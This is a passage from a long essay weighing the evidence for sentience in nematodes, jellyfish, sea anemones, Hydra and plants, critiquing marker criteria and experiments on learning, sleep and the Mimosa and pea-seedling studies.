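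Irvine fully accepts only one of the fourteen signs, learning to avoid a place where something harmful happened. She rejects central processing of harm signals, painkilling chemicals made by the body, and physical stress responses, all of which the worm shows. She thinks several others would be good evidence only in a more demanding form. For example, worms that have encountered a smell together with acid avoid the smell for up to 24 hours, a long time in a life of two or three weeks. But to do this they only have to move towards wherever the smell is weaker. Goldfish that receive shocks in one part of a tank learn which part to avoid, which takes some memory of places.

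Irvine admits that her assumption about the worm may beg the question. Her case against the three signs she rejects depends mostly on this assumption, so someone who suspects that the worm is conscious could accept all her facts without rejecting those signs.

Many of her other objections don't rely on evidence from the worm. Rats can learn to avoid harmful stimulation using the spinal cord alone. The receptors around a wound become more sensitive, so an animal might keep weight off an injured leg without feeling pain. Lame chickens learn to prefer feed that contains a painkiller, but a drop in nociceptive signals might act as a reward whether or not the bird feels relief. The spinal cord is also a better control than the worm, because people with a completely severed cord can report that they feel nothing when a leg pulls away from a pinprick.

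Irvine sets a higher standard than the marker method needs. She looks for behaviour that only felt pain could produce, whereas a marker only has to be more common in sentient animals than in others, so it can be useful despite a false alarm. Her argument about painkillers is still serious. As far as she can tell, every animal with nociceptors also has a system for dampening them, and morphine acts on that system. An animal that meets criterion 1 will therefore almost always meet a loose version of criterion 4, and a reviewer who counts both is counting much of the same evidence twice. Crump and colleagues reply that weak evidence can still add to a larger case. They also want experimenters to show that a drug isn't just making the animal less active.

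Irvine rejects these signs and instead wants evidence of abilities that theories link to consciousness in general, such as spatial memory and decisions that combine many kinds of information. She is more impressed by how hermit crabs inspect a new shell than by the trade-offs they make. The crabs combine sight and touch, and they remember what they learn for up to 40 minutes.

If the worm has spatial memory, as the maze experiment published a year after her paper suggests it might, she faces a difficult choice between taking the worm seriously as a conscious animal and giving up spatial memory as a sign of consciousness. If she gave it up, it would be hard to see what behaviour could ever count as evidence that the worm is conscious.

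Irvine's papers are also hard to reconcile on trade-offs. In 2020 she used the worm to show that an animal can make flexible choices between good and bad without awareness. Her 2022 commentary says that trade-offs are strong evidence on their own, but leaves them out of the worm's score. These positions are consistent only if the trade-off criterion requires more than flexible choice, as Birch thinks it does.

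### Reading the criteria strictly

Birch keeps the marker method but counts a trade-off only if the animal represents what it stands to gain or lose, which excludes the worm's. This could look like an attempt to get rid of an awkward result, since the published criterion requires only flexible weighing and deciding. The timing doesn't settle whether it was, because Birch and colleagues were already doubtful about the worm in their 2021 review, where they thought one reflex seemed to be inhibiting another, but Irvine's paper had come out the year before.

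There are better reasons to think the strict reading is principled. Birch applies a similar standard to sea slugs, setting aside their simplest kind of reward learning because single neurons can do it. He also argues that even the most inclusive theories behind the criteria, which locate sentience in the midbrain, give no reason to count a direct response to a stimulus. And he is willing to reclassify the worm if it meets many of the criteria on this reading.

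But Birch only makes this argument in detail for trade-offs. The strict score on learning is also easy to defend, because the 2022 wording excludes simple conditioning in every animal and nobody has shown trace conditioning in worms. The strict score on criterion 2 is harder to justify, because the criterion requires brain regions that integrate information from different senses, and Birch accepts that the worm's brain does this. He could insist on a larger or more specialised region, but he would need to explain why.

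A fair test would rescore crabs just as strictly. Irvine points out that some of the evidence on painkillers in crustaceans comes from claw movements in crabs and tail flips in shrimps, which are close to reflexes, and that opioids have similar effects on worms. True crabs only just reached the 2021 review's threshold for protection in welfare law, so losing one criterion would put them below it. Brown and Birch's comparison of worms with crabs and bees is a start but covers only trade-offs.

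### Assuming that all animals are conscious

Andrews (2022) argues in *All Animals are Conscious* that the problem is the method itself, because a search for markers is almost bound to end in a positive answer for any animal, even a sponge. Sponges have no neurons, but their larvae swim, avoid light and respond to the surfaces they might settle on. If a larva turned out to tolerate light to reach a better surface, researchers would have to decide whether to consider sponges more likely to feel pain or to treat such trade-offs as weaker evidence of it.

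The list of markers is also open-ended. Andrews (2022), in *Does the sentience framework imply all animals are sentient?*, asks whether confidence in sentience would grow for every animal if researchers added markers for feelings other than pain. According to Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?*, she also says that there are no negative markers, and that researchers tend to downgrade old markers rather than discard them. Her example of a downgraded marker is conversation, which she thinks unconscious language models can now manage.

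This criticism applies more to how people use markers than to the logic behind them. If finding a trait makes sentience more likely, a thorough search that fails to find it makes sentience at least slightly less likely. But reviewers can rarely record such a failure. In a review of octopuses and their relatives, Schnell and colleagues report that whenever a group did not meet a criterion, the reason was a lack of positive evidence, and that they were never confident a group had failed one. The worm is one of the few animals studied well enough that scientists could be confident it had failed a criterion.

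Andrews argues that nobody can work out which animals are conscious without a secure theory of consciousness. Until there is one, she wants scientists to assume that all animals are conscious and ask how they are conscious. Markers would then help describe an animal's experience rather than establish that it has any. But in a post on the *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, a 2024 statement that many animals have a realistic chance of being conscious, she says further study might show that some species are not conscious.

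The scientific benefit she hopes for is plausible. A researcher who takes it for granted that prawns feel nothing has little reason to compare what they do consciously with what they do unconsciously, and that comparison would provide the kind of evidence a theory needs. But a researcher could make the same comparison while treating the question as open. Assuming that animals are sentient also doesn't help much with interpreting results. For instance, it doesn't show whether morphine relieves a worm's pain or only reduces activity in its sensory neurons.

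It is also unclear how anyone would overturn the assumption that the worm is conscious. If Andrews is right that markers can't show that an animal lacks consciousness, scientists would need a secure theory to exclude the worm. But they would build that theory from research that assumed the worm was conscious. To avoid circular reasoning, they would need evidence that doesn't depend on the assumption, such as differences between what people do with and without awareness.

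### Choosing a default, or having none

Part of this disagreement comes from using "assume" in two senses. *Everything and nothing is conscious* (2026) distinguishes the actual hypothesis, which best fits the current evidence, from the working hypothesis, which most advances research in a particular setting. A scientist could think it unlikely that worms are conscious and still design experiments as if they were. In this second sense, Andrews doesn't have to show that all animals are probably conscious. The paper also warns that promoting a working hypothesis can mislead people about what scientists believe. A slogan such as "all animals are conscious" seems especially likely to do so.

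The paper also describes alternatives from other philosophers. Irina Mikhalevich would make whichever hypothesis has the best evidence the default. Elliott Sober thinks that wrongly attributing a mind to an animal and wrongly denying it one are both bad errors, and that scientists can best limit them by avoiding defaults. Mike Dacey argues that no hypothesis should be the default, a position he calls evidentialism.

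Dacey's position rules out both Irvine's starting assumption that the worm is not conscious and Andrews's assumption that it is. This seems right as a rule for judging evidence, since neither assumption is evidence about the worm, but it still requires judgment. Someone who updates a probability has to start somewhere, and someone who starts with a 1% probability that the worm is conscious will end up far from someone who starts at 50%. They also need markers or a theory to tell which findings should change the probability. The advantage is that the starting probability is explicit and can change with each result, whereas a default stays in place until the evidence is strong enough to overturn it.

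If scientists adopt a default, it isn't obvious why it should cover all animals and nothing else. *Everything and nothing is conscious* considers four alternatives: all living beings, all beings with nervous systems, all beings with complex cognition, and everything that exists. Each has unclear boundaries. A default for beings with nervous systems would include the worm and exclude sponges, but it might also include plants if any electrical or chemical system that coordinates perception and behaviour counted as a nervous system.

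The category of animals is easy to apply, but biologists define it largely by features such as having many cells and feeding on organic matter, which have no obvious connection to experience. The argument from scientific benefits doesn't single out animals either, because a botanist or a microbiologist could also find new experiments to do by assuming that their organisms were conscious. To assume consciousness only in animals, Andrews would need a reason to expect experience in them in particular. Neurons are the natural candidate, but sponges don't have any, so relying on neurons would exclude them.

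## Jellyfish, sea anemones and Hydra: learning and sleep without a brain

Neurons are the most obvious reason to expect experience in a worm but not in a sponge. That reason is harder to apply to jellyfish, sea anemones and *Hydra*, which have neurons but nothing that most biologists would call a brain. They also long seemed unable to learn that one event predicts another, but two experiments published in 2023 found evidence of such learning. One of them traced the learning to a structure that each box jellyfish has four of. If a jellyfish has experiences at all, this raises the question of whether it contains one subject of experience or several, which doesn't come up for the nematode.

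### Nets, rings and rhopalia

*Hydra* is a small tube with a foot at one end and a mouth surrounded by tentacles at the other. Its neurons are spread along the length of its body. Without them, the polyp doesn't move and can't catch or swallow prey. *A new look at the architecture and dynamics of the Hydra nerve net* found that the neurons form two nets that don't touch, one in the outer layer of the body and one in the inner layer. Sea anemones are also polyps with diffuse nerve nets.

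Hydrozoan jellyfish, which are swimming relatives of *Hydra*, concentrate most of their nervous system in two rings around the rim of the bell. Nerve nets cover the bell's underside, the mouth and the tentacles (Cunningham, Anderson and Weissbourd, 2024, *Jellyfish for the study of nervous system evolution and function*). A one-centimetre *Clytia*, the hydrozoan with the best genetic tools, has about 10,000 neurons.

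In an 1882 experiment, tiny pieces cut from a hydrozoan jellyfish kept swimming, but most pieces cut from a scyphozoan, the group that includes the common moon jellyfish, did not. In scyphozoans, the neurons that set the swimming rhythm sit in a few clusters on the rim called rhopalia, so a piece without a rhopalium has nothing to drive its swimming.

Nerve nets also have more structure than is visible under a microscope. In *Clytia*, researchers killed one chemically distinct group of neurons, about a tenth of the total. The animals could no longer fold in the edge of the bell to pass food from a tentacle to the mouth, but they could still swim.

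The box jellyfish *Tripedalia cystophora* is about a centimetre across and has four rhopalia hanging from its bell, each with about 1,000 neurons and six eyes, two of which have lenses. *Setting the Pace* describes the rhopalia as integrative centres, one in each quarter of the body, which exchange signals through nerve nets and a ring nerve. When an obstacle appears ahead, the animal pulses faster and contracts the side facing the obstacle slightly later than the rest. According to *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation*, a flap of muscle at the bell's opening also bulges towards the obstacle, and the animal turns away.

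This animal's four rhopalia together have about 4,000 neurons, and there are more in the ring and the nets. News coverage often describes the animal as brainless, with a thousand nerve cells, but that figure covers only one rhopalium. Anders Garm, a biologist who has studied the species for more than a decade, said in Science Friday's *Are Jellyfish Smarter Than We Think?* (2023) that the rhopalia contain "sort of a central nervous system".

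### Learning to avoid mangrove roots

*Tripedalia* hunts tiny crustaceans among the underwater roots of mangrove trees, where a collision can damage its soft body. It judges its distance from a root by how dark the root looks against the water. Murky water makes this unreliable, because a nearby root looks as pale as a distant one does in clear water. Jan Bielecki, Garm and colleagues suspected that the jellyfish must keep relearning how contrast relates to distance.

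To test this, the researchers put jellyfish in a round tank 16 centimetres across, with one of three patterns on the wall, and filmed them for seven and a half minutes. Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn* reports that 12 jellyfish swam among grey and white stripes, which mimicked roots that looked farther away than they were. Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain* (2023) describes the results for the other two patterns.

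| Wall pattern | Collisions at first | Change during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Grey and white stripes | Frequent | Collisions fell from 1.8 to 0.78 a minute; average distance from the wall rose from about 2.5 to 3.6 cm; quick turns away became about four times as common |
| Black and white stripes | Almost none | No increase in turns; slightly greater distance from the wall |
| Plain grey | Frequent | None |

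Garm says that the jellyfish needed three to six collisions to learn. He argues that they must have combined what they saw with what they felt, because neither stripes alone nor collisions alone changed how often they turned.

These controls show that time in a striped tank is not enough to make jellyfish turn more often, and that collisions are not enough to make them avoid a plain wall. But they don't rule out sensitisation. Collisions might make a jellyfish react more strongly to anything it sees, without its learning anything about grey stripes in particular. A sensitised jellyfish in the plain tank would still have hit the wall, because the wall had no visible markings, and jellyfish among the black stripes hardly collided at all, so they had little to sensitise them. A better control would give animals in the grey-striped tank the same number of knocks at times unrelated to their distance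 from a stripe.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs told Science News that he wanted the result to be true but was cautious because the team had tested few jellyfish and the animals' performance varied a lot. Some of the extra distance from the wall may not be due to learning, since the jellyfish among the black stripes drifted inwards too.

The team's second experiment addressed sensitisation more directly. They cut rhopalia off jellyfish and placed each one in a dish facing a screen. A rhopalium keeps working for a while in seawater, and it sends a burst of rapid signals when it would normally make the jellyfish dodge. According to Freethink's *Jellyfish surprise scientists by learning without a brain*, the isolated rhopalia at first responded to moving bars in dark grey but ignored paler ones. The researchers then gave them a weak electric pulse,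 in place of a collision, whenever a bar appeared. Within five minutes, the rhopalia also sent the dodging signal in response to the paler bars. When the bars and pulses did not coincide, the rhopalia did not become more responsive, which suggests that the change depended on the pairing and not just the pulses.

Bielecki and colleagues describe the jellyfish's learning as operant conditioning, in which an animal links its own action to an outcome. The biologist Ken Cheng agrees in a commentary, *Associative learning* (2023), and writes that nobody had convincingly shown operant conditioning in a cnidarian before. But an isolated rhopalium could do nothing to prevent the next pulse, so it learned to associate a pale bar with a pulse. This is classical conditioning with overlapping signals, a kind of learning that people can probably do without awareness.

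The same explanation might apply to the behaviour in the tank. A jellyfish could learn to associate grey stripes with collisions, and the stripes would then trigger a turn it was already built to make. To test for operant conditioning, researchers could compare jellyfish whose turns prevent a knock with partners that receive the same knocks whatever they do. If only the first group learned to turn, the learning must have depended on the turns preventing knocks.

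Some claims about the experiment go further than its results. In the University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023), Garm says that the jellyfish learn about as fast as fruit flies and mice, and that they relearn the day's contrasts each time they start hunting. The number of trials is hard to compare across such different tasks. The daily relearning is a reasonable guess about wild jellyfish, based on a few minutes in a tank. Garm told Science Friday that the team had not measured how long the memory lasts, though he expected it to last half an hour to an hour.

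### Conditioning a sea anemone

The jellyfish result was surprising because earlier studies had found little evidence that cnidarians could learn beyond habituation. In 1905 the biologist Wagner found that *Hydra* stopped contracting when he prodded it repeatedly, although it might only have been tired. According to *On being a Hydra with, and without, a nervous system*, later researchers ruled out fatigue by switching to a light, which made the polyps contract again. Cheng reviewed the field in 2021 and found substantial evidence of habituation, but only a few studies, in sea anemones, that pointed to associative learning. Another survey, *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, treated associative learning as largely absent outside the branch of animals that includes worms, insects and vertebrates.

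Evidence of learning in these animals was scarce partly because few researchers had looked for it. In *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis*, Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher (2023) identify two earlier studies with partial evidence of classical conditioning in anemones, from 1975 and 1982, and note that nobody had replicated either. They tested for conditioning in the starlet sea anemone, a small burrowing species that has no eyes but responds to light.

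The researchers used a pair of needles to deliver a six-volt shock lasting about a second near the animal's mouth, which made it pull in its tentacles. One group received the shock together with a light, 20 times in 50 minutes. A second group received the same lights and shocks at separate times. A third group received only lights, and a fourth received only shocks. Ten minutes after training, they turned on the light alone for a minute. Someone who did not know which group was which then counted how many animals retracted.

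| Treatment (36 animals each) | Retracted at the light |
|---|---|
| Before training | 19% |
| Light only | 11% |
| Shock only | 8% |
| Light and shock at separate times | 30% |
| Light and shock together | 72% |

The most informative comparison is between the last two rows, because those animals received the same stimuli and only the timing differed. In a larger set of experiments, a computer program tracked body length and counted an animal as retracting only if it shortened by more than 10%. Of the 84 paired animals, 49% retracted, compared with 24% of the 82 unpaired animals. Botton-Amiot and colleagues think the program missed some slight retractions that a trained observer could see.

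This is better evidence of association than the jellyfish tank experiment provides, because the unpaired group directly tests for sensitisation. Light-and-shock experiments have a troubled history, though. In the twentieth century, biologists reported conditioning flatworms this way and later made notorious claims about transferring memories from one worm to another. Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026), in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, tried both old and recent procedures and found no evidence of learning, even though flatworms have brains. That doesn't count directly against the anemone result, which had blind scoring and good controls, but it is a reason for other laboratories to repeat the anemone experiment.

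Birch and colleagues doubt that cnidarians meet any of their eight criteria, and neither experiment does much to overturn those doubts. The anemones' light and shock overlapped, and the tightened learning criterion excludes that kind of learning. *Tripedalia* might meet that criterion if it really learned by operant conditioning and if hitting a wall counts as harmful, but meeting one criterion out of eight would still leave it in the bottom grade. Neither animal has shown anything like unlimited associative learning, which Ginsburg and Jablonka regard as a sign of consciousness.

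### What counts as sleep

Researchers can't look for the brain waves of sleep in an animal without a brain, so they define sleep by behaviour. Abrams, Ohdera and colleagues (2025), in *Sleeping upside-down*, use three criteria: the animal becomes less active but can quickly become active again, it takes longer to respond to a disturbance, and it makes up for lost sleep later. Fraigne, Torontali and Pressey (2026), in *Looking back*, add that sleeping animals usually adopt a typical posture.

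Most of the evidence for sleep comes from *Cassiopea*, a jellyfish that rests upside down on the floor of shallow seas and pulses its bell. In 2017 researchers reported that it pulsed more slowly and responded less readily at night, and that it was less active the next morning if they had kept it awake late in the night. Fraigne and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration of sleep in an animal without a central nervous system.

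Abrams and colleagues tested eight *Cassiopea* over four days and nights by suddenly lowering the screen each animal was resting on. Animals that had been pulsing slowly took longer to start swimming than those pulsing fast. When the researchers repeated the drop within two minutes, the difference disappeared, so the slow animals had been in a state they could wake from. Undisturbed animals slept for about 70% of the night. Animals that the researchers woke with repeated bursts of light slept more the next day.

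The team also found a gene that became more active after sleep loss. It codes for a receptor that resembles other animals' receptors for the signalling chemical acetylcholine, which help to control sleep. When they suppressed the gene, the jellyfish slept more during the day.

In January 2026 Lior Appelbaum, Raphaël Aguillon and colleagues reported that the starlet sea anemone also sleeps. According to Nature Asia's *Evolution* (2026), the anemone and the jellyfish *Cassiopea* both sleep for about a third of the day. Changes in light control when *Cassiopea* sleeps, which is mostly at night, while an internal clock controls when the anemone sleeps, which is mostly by day. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Even Though They Don't Have Brains to Rest, Jellyfish and Sea Anemones*, the jellyfish's bells pulsed about 37 times a minute by day and about five times fewer at night, when the animals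 also took roughly twice as long to respond to food or light. The day after a disturbed night, they slept about 50% longer than undisturbed jellyfish.

DNA damage in the neurons of both species built up while the animals were awake and fell while they slept. When the team damaged the DNA deliberately, with ultraviolet light or a chemotherapy drug, the animals slept more. The researchers suggest that sleep may have evolved partly to let neurons repair themselves. The neuroscientist Chiara Cirelli was impressed but wished the team had also kept some of the damaged animals awake, which would have shown whether the repair needs sleep or only rest.

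*Hydra* also has a sleep-like state. Melatonin and GABA, two chemicals involved in mammalian sleep, prolong it. So does dopamine, which has the opposite effect in mammals.

As with the nematode, sleep doesn't show that being awake involves any experience, and these criteria measure only activity and responsiveness. If sleep mainly maintains neurons, every animal with neurons would need it, sentient or not. Fraigne and colleagues argue that much of the chemistry that controls sleep is older than neurons, which would make sleep even less useful for working out which animals feel something.

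### Harm and reward

None of these studies shows that a cnidarian feels pain, and most of the relevant evidence is missing. Cnidarians do defend themselves. When touched, a hydrozoan jellyfish may stop swimming and fold its whole bell in towards its mouth, which biologists call crumpling. But the learning and sleep experiments did not test whether the animals had nociceptors, whether a painkiller changed their responses, or whether an injured animal protected its wound.

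*A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes to the Welfare of Crustaceans* argues that pain should produce rapid learning, because an animal that is slow to avoid harm suffers more damage. On this view, slow learning suggests that pain is not involved. The box jellyfish learned quickly, after only a few collisions, but the isolated rhopalia also learned quickly, in about five training sessions. It seems much more likely that fast learning is weak evidence of pain than that a detached cluster of 1,000 neurons is a serious candidate for feeling it.

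Work on leeches suggests a more useful experiment, which is to test whether injury impairs learning. In *Injury alters sensory, motor, and integrative elements underlying operant conditioning*, Dockendorf and Burrell (2025) trained leeches to cross a gravel obstacle to reach a dark chamber. Injuring the leech's rear sucker disrupted this learning. The injury might have made crossing the gravel physically harder, so the result isn't clear evidence of distress, but it goes beyond a reflex at the site of the wound. None of the studies described here tested whether injury makes *Tripedalia* worse at learning about stripes.

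Cnidarians can suppress one behaviour while performing another. *Clytia* stops swimming while it passes food to its mouth, and in some related species researchers have recorded signals that inhibit the swimming neurons during feeding or crumpling. This resembles what Brown and Birch call unconscious capture, in which one unfelt drive suppresses another. It would count as a motivational trade-off only if the balance between the behaviours shifted with the size of the reward or harm.

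An anemone's stinging cell fires a barb that it can use only once. *Molecular tuning of sea anemone stinging* describes how a channel in the cell's membrane stops it from firing in response to touch alone. Chemicals from prey cause nearby sensory neurons to send a signal that lifts this inhibition, so the cell fires when something touches it and prey chemicals are present. This keeps the cell from wasting its barb, without the cell or the anemone having to weigh whether firing is worthwhile.

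A proper trade-off experiment looks feasible. In *Safety in numbers?*, moon jellyfish could swim near other jellyfish or near an empty compartment, and they spent more time near the empty one. Researchers could use a similar tank to offer food beside something mildly harmful, varying both and testing hungry and fed animals. In *Clytia*, which is transparent, they could also watch many of the neurons involved. If the animals did make a trade-off, Brown and Birch would still want to know whether the animals were acting on a remembered or expected reward or only responding to chemicals in the water.

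### One subject, four or none

If *Tripedalia* feels something when it hits a root, the isolated-rhopalium experiment gives some reason to think that the animal contains four subjects, one in each rhopalium. Each rhopalium has its own eyes, sets its own rhythm and learns when separated from the rest of the body. Each also has more than three times as many neurons as a nematode, so anyone who considers nematodes candidates for sentience can't dismiss a rhopalium for having too few neurons.

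But a part that can work alone after someone cuts it out was not necessarily a separate subject beforehand. Small wedges of a hydrozoan jellyfish can swim by themselves, and there are countless ways to cut the wedges. If every piece that could act alone were already a subject, the number of subjects in the animal would depend on where someone might cut. Similarly, some children grow up conscious after surgeons remove or disconnect either half of the brain, but few people conclude that every child starts out as two subjects.

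The experiment also weakens the argument that learning shows there is a subject of experience. A rat's spinal cord can learn after it is disconnected from the brain, and few people think the cord feels anything by itself. If a rhopalium learns in the same way, the jellyfish's learning may be no better evidence of feeling than the spinal cord's. The comparison isn't perfect, because a spinal cord normally works under a brain and a jellyfish has none. The rhopalia are also among the most likely places for feeling in a box jellyfish, if it feels anything.

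Some evidence suggests that the four rhopalia work as a unit. *Velarium control and visual steering in box jellyfish* tested animals with some rhopalia removed. Those with three left could still steer according to the direction of a moving pattern, though less reliably, while those with only one could not. So steering depends on signals from more than one rhopalium, which meet in the ring nerve or in the muscles of the bell.

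However, coordination is weaker evidence of a unified subject than it seems. A rowing crew moves a boat together without becoming one person. *Neuronal Synchronization and Bidirectional Activity Spread Explain Efficient Swimming* presents a computer model of a whole hydrozoan jellyfish in which neurons produce smooth swimming by synchronising as activity spreads among them. This explanation requires neither a central controller nor a subject of experience.

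This raises the disputed question of whether a subject needs a centre. Those who think it does can point to human experience. Someone who is hungry and has a sore foot feels both from one point of view, and the two feelings compete to influence one decision. That seems to require a place where the information is combined. Barron and Klein's theory, for example, ties experience to a unified model of the body moving through space. On a theory like this, a box jellyfish probably contains no subject, unless a single rhopalium or the ring nerve builds such a model.

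The main reply is that the human brain doesn't have a single meeting point either. Vision, touch and memory rely on different regions, and people have unified experiences because those regions exchange a great deal of information. If so, a subject needs integration but not a centre, and a nerve ring could in principle provide that integration. Cunningham and colleagues describe the nerve rings of hydrozoan jellyfish as the likely central coordinators of their behaviour. This reply seems right about anatomy, but it only shows that a jellyfish could be unified, and whether it is depends on how much information its parts share.

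Garm and Botton-Amiot have both asked whether one rhopalium can pass on what it has learned to the others. Researchers could find out by covering the eyes on three rhopalia while a jellyfish learned to avoid grey stripes, then covering the trained one and testing the other three. If those three had to be trained from scratch, the animal would have four separate memories of its collisions, and it would be harder to regard it as one subject. If they responded as if already trained, the case for one subject would be only slightly stronger, because separate people can share information too. More convincing evidence would come from a jellyfish that saw food with one rhopalium and danger with another and made a graded choice between them.

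Sleep could provide another test. Abrams and colleagues found that the activity of the wakefulness gene varied between the ganglia of a single *Cassiopea*, but they measured sleep by the pulsing of the whole bell. Recording from all the ganglia at once would show whether they fall asleep together or one at a time.

The evidence fits "none" at least as well as "one" or "four", because nothing observed so far requires more than local learning and signals that synchronize the bell's contractions. It does not rule out the other answers.

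Hydra has no clusters to count, but the problem remains. In 2017 Christophe Dupre and Rafael Yuste recorded nearly all of its neurons at once, in polyps whose neurons glow when active. They found that the nerve net contains several circuits, and that the neurons in each circuit fire together. *Spontaneous electrical low-frequency oscillations* describes three major networks, while *A single neuron subset governs a single coactive neuron circuit in Hydra vulgaris* reports five circuits because it includes smaller groups. One network is active when the body contracts. The networks keep firing even when nothing is stimulating the animal.

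It's more natural to think of Hydra's nerve networks as doing different jobs, as the circuits for breathing and walking do in a mammal, than as separate subjects. If each network were a subject, a single polyp would contain several, some of them spread through the same stretch of body. The networks also seem to cooperate. *Multiple neuronal networks coordinate Hydra mechanosensory behavior* reports that in 18 polyps prodded at different pressures, neurons near the mouth fired together with neurons near the foot when the body contracted.

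*Hydra* may also be less divided than its wiring makes it look. In *Dense and distributed neuropeptide network in the nerve net of Hydra vulgaris*, De La Cruz Rothenfusser, Yáñez-Guerra and colleagues (2026) used the animal's genes to work out which neurons could communicate through neuropeptides, which can act without a direct connection between cells. They describe a dense network of these possible links. In the nematode, a chemical that drifts between neurons was central to the choice between reaching food and avoiding harm, so a similar signal might connect parts of *Hydra* that don't touch.

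*Hydra* also makes it hard to say when one animal becomes two. After researchers separate its cells and let them clump together, the cells can form a complete polyp again. *Hydra* normally reproduces by growing a bud on its side. *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net*, published in October 2026, describes how precursor cells gather in the bud and build a new nerve net in stages, so that the young polyp has a full range of behaviours when it detaches. If *Hydra* were sentient, there would be one subject before budding and two after the bud detached. But the new net forms gradually, so there may be no exact moment when the second subject begins. There may likewise be no definite answer to whether a jellyfish is sentient at all.

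## Plants: learning claims, electrical signals and anaesthetics

Plants, unlike jellyfish, have no neurons, so anyone who thinks that plants feel something must either find another structure that serves the same function or argue that feeling doesn't need one. The recent case for plant sentience relies heavily on experiments in which plants seemed to learn, and on the finding that anaesthetics stop some plants from moving. Plants certainly respond to their surroundings in surprising ways, but it is less clear whether they learn, and the kinds of learning tested in these experiments would be weak evidence of feeling even in an animal.

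### Mimosa leaves that stop folding

*Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, folds its leaves within seconds of a touch or jolt. Folding probably protects it from leaf-eating animals, but photosynthesis drops by up to 40% while the leaves are closed. A plant that could ignore harmless jolts would therefore gain energy, especially in dim light.

The biologist Monica Gagliano and three colleagues tested this by dropping potted plants 15 centimetres down a rail onto foam, which made every leaf close. *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower* (Gagliano, Renton and colleagues, 2014) describes how they trained 56 plants, half in bright light and half in dim light. Each plant went through seven sets of 60 drops in one day, with five or ten seconds between drops. Leaves began to reopen after the first four to six drops, and later in the day they stopped closing at all. The plants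 in dim light stopped closing their leaves sooner.

This looks like habituation, but the plants might have been unable to fold any more, or whatever senses a jolt might have become less sensitive. To check, the researchers shook each plant at 250 revolutions per minute for five seconds after its sixth set of drops. The leaves folded, but they stayed open again when the drops resumed ten minutes later.

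The shake shows that the plants could still fold, but it is poor evidence that they could still sense the drops. The plant biologist Lincoln Taiz said in Technology Networks' *The Case Against Plant Consciousness* that the shaking was "quite violent" and stronger than the drop. Plants that had become less sensitive might fail to detect the drops but still respond to the shake, without having learned to ignore the drops.

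Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski (2017), in *Plants learn and remember*, replied to Robert Biegler, who had raised the same problem earlier. They argued that the plants must still have sensed the drops, because the plants "responded again" after the shake. But the plants responded by keeping their leaves open, which a plant that no longer sensed the drops would also do. The result would have been more informative if the shake had made the plants start folding their leaves in response to drops again.

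A better control would be an unfamiliar jolt no stronger than the drop. Researchers have done something similar with roots, which turn towards the negative electrode in an electric field. In *Long-term root electrotropism reveals habituation and hysteresis*, this response weakened after about three hours. After 17 hours the researchers reversed the field without making it stronger, and the roots immediately turned the other way. A field study of wild Mimosa in Costa Rica, *Memory and habituation to harmful and non-harmful stimuli in a field population* (2021), found that plants habituated to very light touches but not to simulated leaf damage. This could be because they ignore only harmless stimuli, or because damage is a stronger stimulus than a light touch.

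Long-lasting memory would be better evidence of learning, because dulled senses usually recover quickly. Six days after training, Gagliano's dim-light plants kept their leaves as open as they had at the end of training, while openness in the bright-light plants fell by 23%. However, the researchers took these measurements only after another 60 drops, and they acknowledge that the plants might have habituated again during that time.

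The more famous claim, that Mimosa remembers for a month, has the same weakness. After training, some plants were moved from dim to bright light and left undisturbed for 28 days. After the next 60 drops, their leaves were about as open as at the end of training, but also about as open as after their first 60 drops. So leaf openness after 60 drops can't show whether the plants remembered or were starting again.

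The speed at which the plants habituated again is more promising evidence. On the sixth day, Gagliano and colleagues saw some plants reopen after only two or three drops, and the wild plants in Costa Rica habituated faster if they had been touched the same way 15 days before. Mimosa probably habituates, and may remember for a couple of weeks. But *Hydra* also habituates, and Birch and colleagues left habituation off their list of markers of sentience.

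### Peas, fans and blue light

Gagliano next made a bolder claim, that peas can learn that one event predicts another. In the experiment, reported in *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) grew each seedling in the dark at the base of a Y-shaped pipe. They could attach a small fan and a blue light to either arm. Pea seedlings grow towards blue light, but a breeze alone did not affect which arm they entered.

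Training lasted three days, with three sessions a day. In each session the fan ran alone for an hour, then together with the light for half an hour, and then the light stayed on alone for another half hour. The light came from the same arm as the breeze for some seedlings and from the opposite arm for others. It moved between arms over the three days, so its last position did not reliably predict its next one.

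On the fourth day the researchers ran only the fan. They placed it so that a seedling using the fan as a cue for light would grow away from the arm where the light had last shone. Other seedlings got neither fan nor light.

| Seedlings in the first experiment | Grew where the fan predicted light | Grew where the light had last shone |
|---|---|---|
| Light and fan on the same arm in training | 8 of 13 (62%) | 5 of 13 |
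| Light and fan on opposite arms in training | 9 of 13 (69%) | 4 of 13 |
| Trained, but no fan on the last day | – | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Of the 26 tested seedlings, 17 grew into the arm where the fan signalled light. This isn't far from chance, since 26 seedlings choosing at random would do at least as well about 8% of the time. The result is impressive only because all 19 controls grew towards the last light instead of splitting evenly between the arms.

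In 2019, Taiz, Alkon and colleagues questioned this part of the result in *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness*. They knew of no earlier research in which seedlings had remembered the direction of the previous day's light and grown that way in the dark. They suggested that some shoots had bent into an arm during the last training session and become trapped there, which kept them from straightening up overnight. Gagliano and colleagues had checked for this in a pilot study, where the shoots were still about a centimetre short of the fork when training ended.

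Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with 320 seedlings in the four main groups. Markel excluded those that grew too fast or too slowly, which left 203. An observer who had no other part in the work scored the plants in random order while Markel was in another room, whereas in the original study the experimenters had scored the plants themselves.

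In Markel's experiment, the fan made no significant difference to where the seedlings grew. Chance alone would produce differences this large more than a third of the time. But Markel's controls also behaved differently from Gagliano's. They grew towards where the light had last been only slightly more often than away from it, and the tendency was significant in only one of the two main control groups.

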